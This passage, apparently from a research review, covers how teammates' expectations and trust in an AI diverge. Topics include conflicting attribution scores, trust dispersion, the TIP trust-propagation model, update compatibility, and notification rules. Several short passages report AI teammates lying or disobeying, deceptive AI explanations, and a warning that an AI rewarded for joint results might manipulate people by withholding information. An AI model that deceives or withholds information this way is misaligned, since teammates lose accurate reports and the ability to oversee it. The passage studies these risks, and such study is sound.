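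In the treasure task, the robot also inferred which strategy the person had chosen and followed it, so the team could still succeed after a mismatch. Adapting this way is harder in a larger team, where two people may start on different strategies.

### Two explanations of one decision

Teammates can make different predictions if one sees a heat map and another sees a set of similar cases, or if they use different tools to score the same facts. Suppose a robot stops at a doorway if somebody is standing in it or if the floor is wet. If both are true, two teammates who use different tools to score how much each fact mattered may get different scores.

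The first tool removes one fact at a time and checks whether the decision changes. The robot would stop for the wet floor even if the person weren't there, and for the person even if the floor were dry, so each fact gets a score of 0.

The second tool uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It starts with neither fact, adds them one at a time in every order, and credits each fact with the change it makes. Whichever fact comes first makes the robot stop, so each gets full credit in one of the two orders and scores ½ on average.

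Someone who sees two zeros may conclude that the robot would have stopped anyway. Someone who sees two halves may conclude that it takes both facts to make it stop. They would then expect different things at the next doorway:

| Next doorway | Expected from 0 and 0 | Expected from ½ and ½ | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person there, floor dry | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Nobody there, floor wet | Stop | Go | Stop |
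| Nobody there, floor dry | Stop | Go | Go |

They disagree about all three. Reading the scores more carefully wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the Shapley values are ½ and ½ whether the robot stops when either fact is true or only when both are. If both are required, whichever fact comes second gets the credit.

For this robot it would be better to state the rule, which takes one sentence, than to give everyone the same tool's scores.

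### When different views help

Teammates who see an AI differently may catch more of its mistakes, but the evidence for this has weakened. The 2010 results seem to support it, since teams whose members had different knowledge, and knew who knew what, did better than teams with merely similar or accurate mental models. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies. The correlation with performance fell to 0.29 for this divided knowledge, and rose from 0.32 to 0.39 for similarity and accuracy taken together.

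If the update kept all the earlier results, its new results on divided knowledge must have averaged only about 0.17 before correction for measurement error, compared with 0.37 in the original set. Divided knowledge was still more strongly linked to how well teams worked together (0.44 compared with 0.32), though that estimate is much less certain.

Even the stronger result from 2010 would not support giving people conflicting explanations. Teammates who divide knowledge among themselves know whom to ask, whereas two people who don't realize they expect different things from a robot have no reason to ask.

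Different views are more useful when people are checking the AI's work and either of them can stop it. Suppose each of two people misses 20% of its faulty actions and objects to 10% of its sound ones. If they think exactly alike, the second person adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 4% of the faulty actions but stops 19% of the sound ones. Over 1,000 actions, the results would be:

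| Faulty actions by the AI | Extra faults caught by different views | Extra sound actions stopped | Needless stops per extra fault caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 88 | 28 |
| 200 | 32 | 72 | 2 |

With a fairly reliable AI, independent checking is worthwhile only if letting one fault through is worse than about 28 needless stops. That could easily be true for a drug dose, but probably not for a robot's choice of shelf. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking causes only two needless stops for each extra fault caught, so it is much easier to justify.

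The team also needs time to object, and the crews at Überlingen had only half a minute.

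## Effects on trust

A wrong expectation can keep affecting a team after the task ends. If the insider waits at P9 and the robot never comes, he may ignore its next message even if that one is right. The commander, who lost nothing by the mistake, may keep believing everything the robot sends.

Trust is an attitude. *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, by Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, uses a standard definition from research on organisations, in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the AI's advice or leaving a job to it. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, argues that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. But trust and reliance can differ, as a commander with no time to draw her own map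 may use a robot's map without trusting it.

Trust in an AI is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is in the situation at hand. Suppose an AI advises firefighters on whether a room is safe to enter. It is right 90% of the time in clear air and 50% in smoke, and half the rooms have smoke. Without the AI, each firefighter is right 70% of the time in either condition. They follow the AI whenever they think it is more likely to be right.

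| Firefighter | Trust in clear air | Trust in smoke | Follows the AI | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim | 95% | 95% | Always | 70% |
| Lena | 45% | 45% | Never | 70% |
| Omar | 90% | 50% | In clear air only | 80% |

Kim and Lena's average trust is 70%, which is how often the AI is right. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that they trusted the AI exactly the right amount, when Kim relies on it too much and Lena ignores it. Two people like Omar would have the same average and make a third fewer mistakes. Kim and Lena may also act in conflicting ways. If the AI warns them both to leave a room, Kim will go and Lena may stay.

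For this reason, Nols and colleagues want researchers to report how widely trust varies within a team, which they call its dispersion, as well as the average. Earlier research linked wide dispersion to worse performance in human teams. Nols and colleagues expect, but did not test, that wide dispersion also makes it harder for teams to agree on whether to accept an AI's advice, though less so if people feel safe speaking up. Lena could then tell Kim what she has seen the AI do in smoke. Dispersion is sometimes appropriate. If a robot delivers reliably to one floor of a building but often gets stuck on the way to another, people on the two floors should trust it to different degrees.

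### Experience and word of mouth

A person's trust in an AI changes with their own experience of it and with what teammates tell them. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) followed people's trust in an automated vehicle from one intersection to the next. Trust usually rose slowly, fell sharply when people saw that the vehicle wasn't perfect, and recovered after it had performed well for a while. But the way trust changed varied a lot between people, and those who had already had good experiences with vehicle automation tended to start with high trust.

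*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that trust after 40 trials depended on how reliable the automation was and how trusting the person was in general. Two teammates with the same experience of a robot could therefore still trust it to different degrees.

Researchers know less about word of mouth. The National Academies committee thinks that reputation and gossip affect trust in AI, and that they may matter more as AI systems take on more independent roles. The committee's model of trust covers only two parties, so it can't represent gossip.

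*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) examined how a teammate's opinion of an AI affects a person's trust in it. An online experiment measured how trustworthy people thought an AI was, and a second study observed how people behaved towards an AI with a physical body, with money at stake. In both, participants trusted the AI more when a human teammate trusted it more, except when they thought the teammate was untrustworthy. The second study is important because it measured behaviour. But it was observational, so teammates' trust may have been similar partly because they had seen the AI do the same things.

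### A model of how trust passes between people

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, combine both influences in a trust inference and propagation model, or TIP. It represents a person's trust in a robot with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine its shape, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence. The person's predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

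t = α / (α + β)

Someone with α = 6 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.75, and so does someone with α = 60 and β = 20. The second person has far more evidence, so one failure will change their trust much less. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the beta distribution for one person and one robot, partly because trust ratings are bounded, as the distribution is, and because it allows a failure to affect trust more than a success does.

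The model changes α and β in two ways:

1. After the person works with the robot, a success adds s to α and a failure adds f to β.
2. After a teammate reports a trust of r in the robot, the person compares r with their own trust t. If r is higher, α increases by ŝ · T · (r − t). If r is lower, β increases by f̂ · T · (t − r).

T is how much the person trusts the teammate, so a report from a teammate they distrust has little effect, as in *You, Me, and the AI*. The weights s, f, ŝ and f̂ vary by person.

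Suppose Ines and Jon both start with α = 6 and β = 2. Ines sees the robot succeed once, and Jon sees it fail once. They then tell each other how much they trust it. Let s = 2, f = 4, ŝ = 5, f̂ = 10 and T = 0.8 for both of them.

| Stage | Ines: α, β | Ines's trust | Jon: α, β | Jon's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6, 2 | 0.75 | 6, 2 | 0.75 |
| After their own experience | 8, 2 | 0.80 | 6, 6 | 0.50 |
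| After talking | 8, 4.4 | 0.65 | 7.2, 6 | 0.55 |

Talking reduces the gap between the two teammates' trust levels from 0.30 to 0.10. It also lowers their average trust from 0.65 to 0.60, mostly because these weights make a bad report count twice as much as a good one. If their trust in each other were only 0.2, they would end up at 0.75 and 0.51, a gap of 0.24.

If each had seen both events, their trust would be 8/14, or 0.57. After the conversation, Ines's trust is still above that and Jon's is still below it, because they shared their ratings but not what they had seen. This matters more if the robot fails only on stairs. Both should then trust it on flat floors but not on stairs, which they couldn't learn by exchanging overall ratings. Jon would help Ines more by telling her where the robot failed.

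The model describes how people's trust changes, which isn't always how it should change. With these weights, someone who works for a long time with a robot that succeeds 90% of the time will trust it at about 0.82, because each failure counts twice as much as a success.

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people, each of which searched for targets with two drones. The model fitted people's trust ratings significantly better than one that used only direct experience. However, the simpler model is the full one with ŝ and f̂ set to zero, and the researchers compared the two on the ratings they had used to set the weights. The full model therefore had an advantage whether or not teammates influenced each other. Predicting the ratings of new pairs, or later ratings from the same pairs, would be a stronger test. The study was also about how well the drones performed, so it can't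 show whether the model works when people hear different explanations.

### Why distrust may spread more easily

In the example, bad reports count for more than good ones, which has some experimental support. Duan and others ran a laboratory experiment with 40 people in which two linked teams, each with two people and an AI, flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. People formed their opinions mainly by working with the AI inside their team, but word of mouth had more influence between teams, particularly when it was negative. People were also more inclined to believe members of their own team.

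Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with AI. They found that opinions spread most readily from a source the listener trusted, which could be another AI. An AI that confuses one respected team member may therefore lose the trust of colleagues who understood it.

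Teammates who influence each other may become more similar in their trust over time. This happens to Ines and Jon under the TIP formulas, and their trust would get closer still if they talked again. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, found the opposite in a simulation that combined conversations, experience of the automation and turn-taking. Team members' trust diverged, and small early differences could lead to very different results. Renata and Lee report that this is consistent with data from people, and point out that most studies last only hours or days, which may be too short for such differences to develop.

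One plausible reason trust diverges is that people who distrust a system stop using it. If Jon asks a colleague to fetch his supplies from now on, he won't see the robot's next ten successes, but Ines will. Unless they talk often, their levels of trust in the robot will move further apart.

### Does inconsistency lower trust?

Sreedharan and colleagues warned that separate explanations might contradict each other and make a team lose trust in the robot. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. No published experiment seems to have given teammates contradictory explanations of one AI and then measured their trust.

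One reason for doubt is that a contradiction affects only people who notice it. If a robot privately tells Ines that it never uses the stairs and tells Jon that it sometimes does, both may trust it completely until they compare notes. Even then, Ines may decide that Jon misheard and lose trust in him rather than in the robot. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words (2025)* suggests a way to test this. In that experiment, 42 people worked with an AI and a teammate trained to express high, neutral or low trust in it. A similar teammate could report an explanation from the AI that contradicts the one the participant heard.

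The reason for an inconsistency also affects trust. *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (Zhang et al., 2023) reports an online experiment with 156 people in which AI teammates explained unexpected behavior. Explanations raised trust when the AI had disobeyed an order and lowered it when the AI had lied. A good reason for disobeying suggests that the AI was still trying to help, while explaining a lie confirms that it is willing to deceive people.

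In a team, the effect may depend on who hears the explanation. If the robot disobeys the commander and explains itself only to her, the insider sees the disobedience but doesn't learn the reason. The commander may then trust the robot more than the insider does, even though they watched the same event.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much people felt they trusted the AI, not whether they would rely on it. Other studies suggest that the two can differ. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in meals with an AI's help. People more often trusted the AI to an appropriate degree when its explanations disclosed possible bias in its data or algorithms, but their stated trust grew and recovered best when the explanations emphasised its honesty. A designer who chose the explanation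 that most raised trust ratings would therefore have missed the one that best supported appropriate trust.

Changes in trust do not always affect how well people do their jobs. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI that acted unethically lost its teammates' trust but had regained it by the third mission. People's trust in their human and AI teammates was not significantly linked to their individual performance.

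In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) measured reliance more directly by asking people when they would take over from a simulated car. They trained the car to drive well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy of only accelerating or only braking. Each of the 160 participants watched five clips of its driving, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Participants chose better if their clips came from a set that an algorithm had rated as good for predicting the car's actions, and they were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

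Each participant worked alone. The questions forced them to take over in one of the two scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would intervene on a real drive. In a small pilot study, people whose clips included a collision tended to associate the car with other scenes that had collisions, whatever the car's speed or choice of lane. This is a concern for teams because two teammates could see equally accurate clips of one car, and the one whose clips included a crash might rely on the car much less.

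### When trust ought to fall

Lower trust is harmful only if it makes people rely on the AI less than they should. Suppose someone explains to Kim, who works with a firefighting AI, that it can't see well in smoke. Her trust in the AI in smoky conditions falls from 95% to 50%, so she starts using her own judgement there, and she is now right 80% of the time instead of 70%. Her score on a questionnaire about overall trust would fall even though her decisions had improved.

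The same explanation would not help her if it made her distrust the AI everywhere. She would then behave like Lena and still be right 70% of the time, but more of her mistakes would happen in clear air. An explanation of a weakness should therefore show where the AI still works well.

Consistent explanations can make trust less accurate if they are false. Suppose the AI tells the whole team that it sees equally well in smoke. Everyone believes this, so their trust in the AI in smoke is 0.9 (α = 18, β = 2). They then follow advice that is right half the time in smoke, although they would be right 70% of the time on their own. In the TIP model, talking to each other can't correct their trust, because they all give the AI the same rating, so r − t is zero.

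They have to learn from experience instead. With the same weights as Ines and Jon, two successes and two failures in smoke would lower their trust to 22/32, or 0.69, just low enough for them to stop following the AI there. If only one room in twenty had smoke, those four results would take about eighty rooms, even if the team could always see when the AI was wrong and judged it separately in smoke and in clear air.

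If the AI had told Kim that it could see in smoke and told Lena that it couldn't, they could at least have noticed the problem. Contradictions can be useful in this way, as the conflicting maps were in Narayanan and Feigh's experiment.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found something similar in an online study of deceptive AI explanations, presented in 2025. People found logically invalid explanations less credible, which made the deception less effective. But a false explanation can be logically valid. The participants, mostly US citizens fluent in English, also judged the explanations alone, whereas Kim and Lena would have each other's agreement to reassure them.

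## Keeping expectations aligned when the policy or the team changes

Teammates' expectations of an AI system tend to drift apart, even if they start out accurate and matching. An update can change what the system does, and a newcomer hasn't heard the explanations everyone else has. One person joining a team of eight also adds one prediction of the AI and 16 predictions between teammates, because the newcomer and each of the eight have to predict each other.

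People who have been on the team from the start also learn from different events. Suppose an AI inspects parts and makes mistakes only on blue squares. Two inspectors have both seen it fail on a blue square. The first has also seen it succeed on a red square, so he blames the colour. The second has also seen it succeed on a blue circle, so she blames the shape. They now disagree about blue circles and red squares, although each has seen the case that would correct the other.

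### When a better system makes a team worse

An update can make an AI more accurate and still break people's expectations. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, with a compatibility of 90%:

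| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

People who knew exactly when to trust the old version accepted its answer in 80 cases and worked out the other 20 themselves. If they do the same with the new version, they will accept eight wrong answers. They also won't benefit from the 13 improvements, because they will still be working out those cases themselves.

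In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. At those rates, 100 cases would bring in $3.20 before the update and $1.60 just after it. Once people had fully learned the new version, they would earn $3.40 per 100 cases. If learning it took 100 cases, they would need another 800 to make up the loss.

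Each participant in the experiment worked alone with an AI called Marvin and judged 150 objects. After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Marvin was wrong about objects that fit a simple pattern, such as all blue squares. For some participants, the update only narrowed the pattern, for example to small blue squares, and they did better than they would have without an update. For others, it introduced new mistakes, and they did worse than people who kept the less accurate version. Participants could not judge the objects by eye, so the effect may be smaller for experts who can spot a bad answer.

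*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update to her diagnostic system raises its overall accuracy from 70% to 90%, but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%. She may notice the drop and start ignoring the system's good advice about other moles, or she may not notice and accept more bad advice.

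In a team, one update can affect colleagues in opposite ways. Suppose Pia sees the facial moles and Ravi sees the rest, and the 100 cases in the table are divided equally between them:

| | Pia | Ravi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| New mistakes | 7 | 1 |
| Old mistakes corrected | 3 | 10 |
| New version right | 36 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Compatibility | 82.5% | 97.5% |

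An explanation could teach Pia to recognise the seven new mistakes, but she would still be worse off, because she could rely on the system in only 36 cases instead of 40. If Ravi tells her how much the system has improved, that will be true for his patients but not hers.

The score doesn't count improvements as disruptions, but they can still disrupt a team. If there are only two possible answers, the new version behaves differently in 21 of the 100 cases, including the 13 it now gets right. Suppose a porter meets a robot at the stairs every evening because it can't use the lift. After an update, the robot takes the lift while he waits at the stairs. The share of situations in which an AI's behaviour stays the same is a useful second measure for people who coordinate their actions with it.

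Developers can train a new version to avoid new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss L, the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce:

L_c = L + λ · D

D is the same penalty, counted only for cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. The researchers tested this on predictions of reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. With ordinary training, compatibility was only 40–76%. The extra term could raise it somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility sometimes required a significant loss. The new versions had learned from 25 times as many examples as the old ones, so routine updates may be more compatible.

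An update needs to preserve only the correct answers that somebody relies on. For a team, that means the correct answers in every case where at least one member trusts the AI. Bansal and colleagues think tracking this may be too hard for a system with many users, in which case developers should try to preserve all correct answers.

Martinez and colleagues instead fit the update to one user, by weighting cases from that person's history more heavily in training. They tested this on existing datasets, without anyone using the updated systems. In one test, the "users" were ten students whose answers the model had to predict. On a measure that combined accuracy and compatibility, the median gain was about 10%. One student's result improved by 307%, and three students' results got slightly worse. If Pia and Ravi had personal versions, they might get different diagnoses of the same mole when they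 consulted each other. A robot they shared could follow only one policy at a time.

### Reviewing the task afterwards

Military teams often hold an after-action review, in which members go over a mission alone and then together. They classify each error as one of perception, decision-making or execution. This classification helps teammates predict an AI, because they may explain the same failure differently. If a robot drives past someone who needs help, one teammate may think it didn't detect the person, another that it decided not to stop, and a third that it couldn't brake, so each will expect something different next time.

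*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* describes a tool for reviewing a game of Minecraft in which a person and an AI build a house. It works as follows:

1. The tool takes in a log of events, a written description of the task and the AI's decision process, and videos from both players' viewpoints.
2. It plays the videos side by side and marks the moments when the AI made a decision.
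3. The player pauses and types a question, such as why the AI kept chopping wood when the player already had enough.
4. A language model answers, using the log, the description and the time at which the player paused.

The player might learn that the AI was still in an earlier phase of its decision tree and plan around that in the next game. The language model receives text but not the videos, so it can't explain anything missing from the text. The paper also cites an earlier user study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not always accurate.

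The paper reports no results. It proposes a study in which one person and one AI would build a house three times, with or without the tool, and leaves teams with several people for later. In such a team, members who questioned the tool separately could get different explanations. It would be safer for each person to write down why they think the AI acted as it did, and then for the team to review the important moments together. The notes would show where members disagreed before anyone heard the tool's explanation.

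### Noticing a mismatch during the task

A review comes too late to help with the current task. An AI could instead watch what people do and infer when their expectations have diverged. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) presents an algorithm that could support this. In the paper's example, Alice and a robot called Rob have to move heavy boxes that neither can lift alone, so nothing gets moved if they head for different boxes.

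The algorithm needs a model of the task and recordings of what the team members did. Some of the recordings have labels showing what each member was aiming for at the time. It then takes these steps:

1. Make a rough guess at how somebody with each aim would behave.
2. Use that guess to infer the aims in the unlabelled recordings, allowing for people to change their minds.
3. Use the inferred aims to improve the guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

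The output is a policy for each team member that depends on both the situation and their current aim. If someone's aim stays the same, and all aims were equally likely at first, then

P(aim x | actions) ∝ π(a₁ | s₁, x) · π(a₂ | s₂, x) · …

where each factor is the probability of one action in the situation at that moment. Suppose people heading for the left box step left 80% of the time, and people heading for the right box do so 20% of the time. Two steps to the left make it 94% likely that Alice wants the left box (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If Rob has taken two steps to the right, and the same percentages apply in reverse, there is about an 89% chance that they want different boxes.

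The algorithm learned team policies better than the methods Seo and Unhelkar compared it with, both on artificial tasks and on recordings of people working with artificial agents. They didn't test whether warning a team about a mismatch would help. Lindley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Seo and others inferred mismatched mental models in simulated healthcare teams, again from a model of the task and the members' actions.

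This approach can detect a mismatch only once it affects behaviour. If both boxes are to the left, the first few steps won't show a mismatch. The approach also has to allow for harmless differences, since Alice and Rob could sensibly go to separate boxes if each box were light enough for one person. When a mismatch would matter, a short question such as "Are you going to the left box?" may be enough to check the inference and start correcting it.

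### Spreading an explanation over the task

Repairing expectations takes attention, and a team in the middle of a task may have little to spare. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, divide a model-reconciliation explanation into parts and give each one when the listener needs it. They compare this to a voice assistant helping a man get ready for work. It tells him there are no coffee beans when he is about to make coffee, and that his car is broken when it is time to call a taxi.

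The robot starts with its own model, its estimate of the listener's model and its plan. In the first version of the method, it does the following:

1. Work out what plan the listener expects, and find the first step where the robot's plan differs.
2. Choose corrections that make this step match, without leaving out anything that would later make the earlier steps look wrong.
3. Give those corrections just before the step, then repeat for the next difference.

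By the end of the explanation, the listener's expected plan matches the robot's. An exact search for the parts of the explanation is slow, so the researchers used a faster one that sometimes has to go back and change an earlier part. The robot therefore has to prepare the whole explanation before giving the first part, even though it delivers the parts gradually.

A second version explains only the robot's next action, on the assumption that busy people don't look back at earlier ones. A third allows for several equally good plans and needs to match only one of them.

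In a study with a simulated rover, people found these explanations less mentally demanding than the alternatives and much preferred them. The method models one listener, and the effort ratings don't show whether the explanations would help people coordinate better.

With several listeners, the robot also has to consider when each person needs the information. If Mark had promised a colleague a lift, she would need to hear about the car long before he did. The robot should therefore give each part of the explanation before anyone has to make a decision that depends on it. Later parts also build on earlier ones, so anyone who joins halfway through needs a way to catch up.

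### Joining work that has already started

Teams that work with AI agents for months often rely on shared files for explanations. The files record goals, plans and past decisions, so agents and people can look them up, even people who weren't there when the team made them. But the team's understanding of the work can change without anyone updating the files.

Lindley and colleagues saw this in all three settings they studied. The scientific team kept a shared repository, but members didn't always check it for updates, and it didn't highlight what had changed. When members handed over code or analyses written by an agent, they often explained what the agent had done but left out the reasons the next person needed. In the machine-learning team, people who missed a meeting caught up by talking to colleagues, which left no written record for the next person who missed one. Agents also produced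 more work than any one person could follow.

The researchers' own team had the most complete records but still had problems. Its agents consulted the written goals and plans first, but people often developed new ideas in meetings without updating those documents. An agent could therefore correctly follow a month-old goal and surprise everyone who had discussed newer ideas at last week's meeting. In a system like this, editing a goal file can change an agent's behaviour as much as a software update can, so teammates may need to hear about the edit too.

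Keeping a record of everything doesn't help a newcomer much. The team had 186 meeting transcripts, which would take 31 hours to read at ten minutes each. Lindley and colleagues suggest marking whether a goal or plan is current, whether later work has replaced it, and who disagrees with it. The record should also include the reasons for a decision when people need them to assess it. A newcomer could then start with what is current and look up the history when something seems odd.

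They describe shared work as a cycle in which people build an understanding, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. Rebuilding matters most before a step that is hard to undo, transfers responsibility or commits the team to one interpretation. Handovers and returns after an absence are obvious times to do it.

In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, which draws on a workshop with 70 researchers, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) think AI could maintain such records itself, including the evidence, assumptions and limits of its models. Someone who joins midway hasn't seen the AI's earlier successes and failures, so the record should also show where the AI has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues also warn that an AI rewarded for the results of joint work might learn to influence people by withholding information. If such an AI keeps the record, people need to be able to check its entries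 against the original sources.

Researchers have studied only one of these proposals, shared records, in working teams with several people. Lindley and colleagues studied four people in one team and seven in another, as well as themselves. They observed what went wrong but have not tested whether their framework prevents it. Chen and colleagues' paper contains no experiment. The workshop participants named the shortage of long-term studies as a barrier to progress.

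### When to tell everyone

Announcing every change to prevent drift soon takes a lot of time. If nine people each spend two minutes on a weekly notice, the team loses about 16 hours a year. Frequent notices may also get less attention. If five people each read 90% of notices, independently of one another, all five will read a given notice about 59% of the time. If each reads only half, that drops to about 3%.

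Telling only the people affected is often enough. Suppose an update changes where a robot leaves parcels after 6 pm, and only two of the team's nine people work that late. Without a notice, each of the two would probably go to the wrong place once and lose 15 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. A notice takes two minutes per person, so telling all nine would take 18 minutes, while telling only those two would take four. But if one of the two collects parcels for the other, they should get the notice together so that each knows the other has seen it.

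No study appears to have tested rules for deciding who should hear about an update. The following would be a reasonable starting point:

- **Everyone, before the update takes effect:** it makes something false that the whole team has been told, or it could cause serious harm and nobody knows who relies on the old behaviour.
- **Everyone whose work meets at that point, together:** it changes a handover or another action that people have to coordinate.
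- **The people who rely on the old behaviour:** it introduces mistakes, or removes a weakness they have planned around, but doesn't affect how they work with others.
- **The record only:** it changes nothing that anyone acts on.

Developers can also reduce the number of notices by releasing small updates together. They should switch all teammates to the new version at the same time, because a gradual release would leave some learning a policy that others no longer have. A fix for a dangerous fault can't wait for the next release, but the team could stop using the affected function until everyone who depends on it has confirmed the change.
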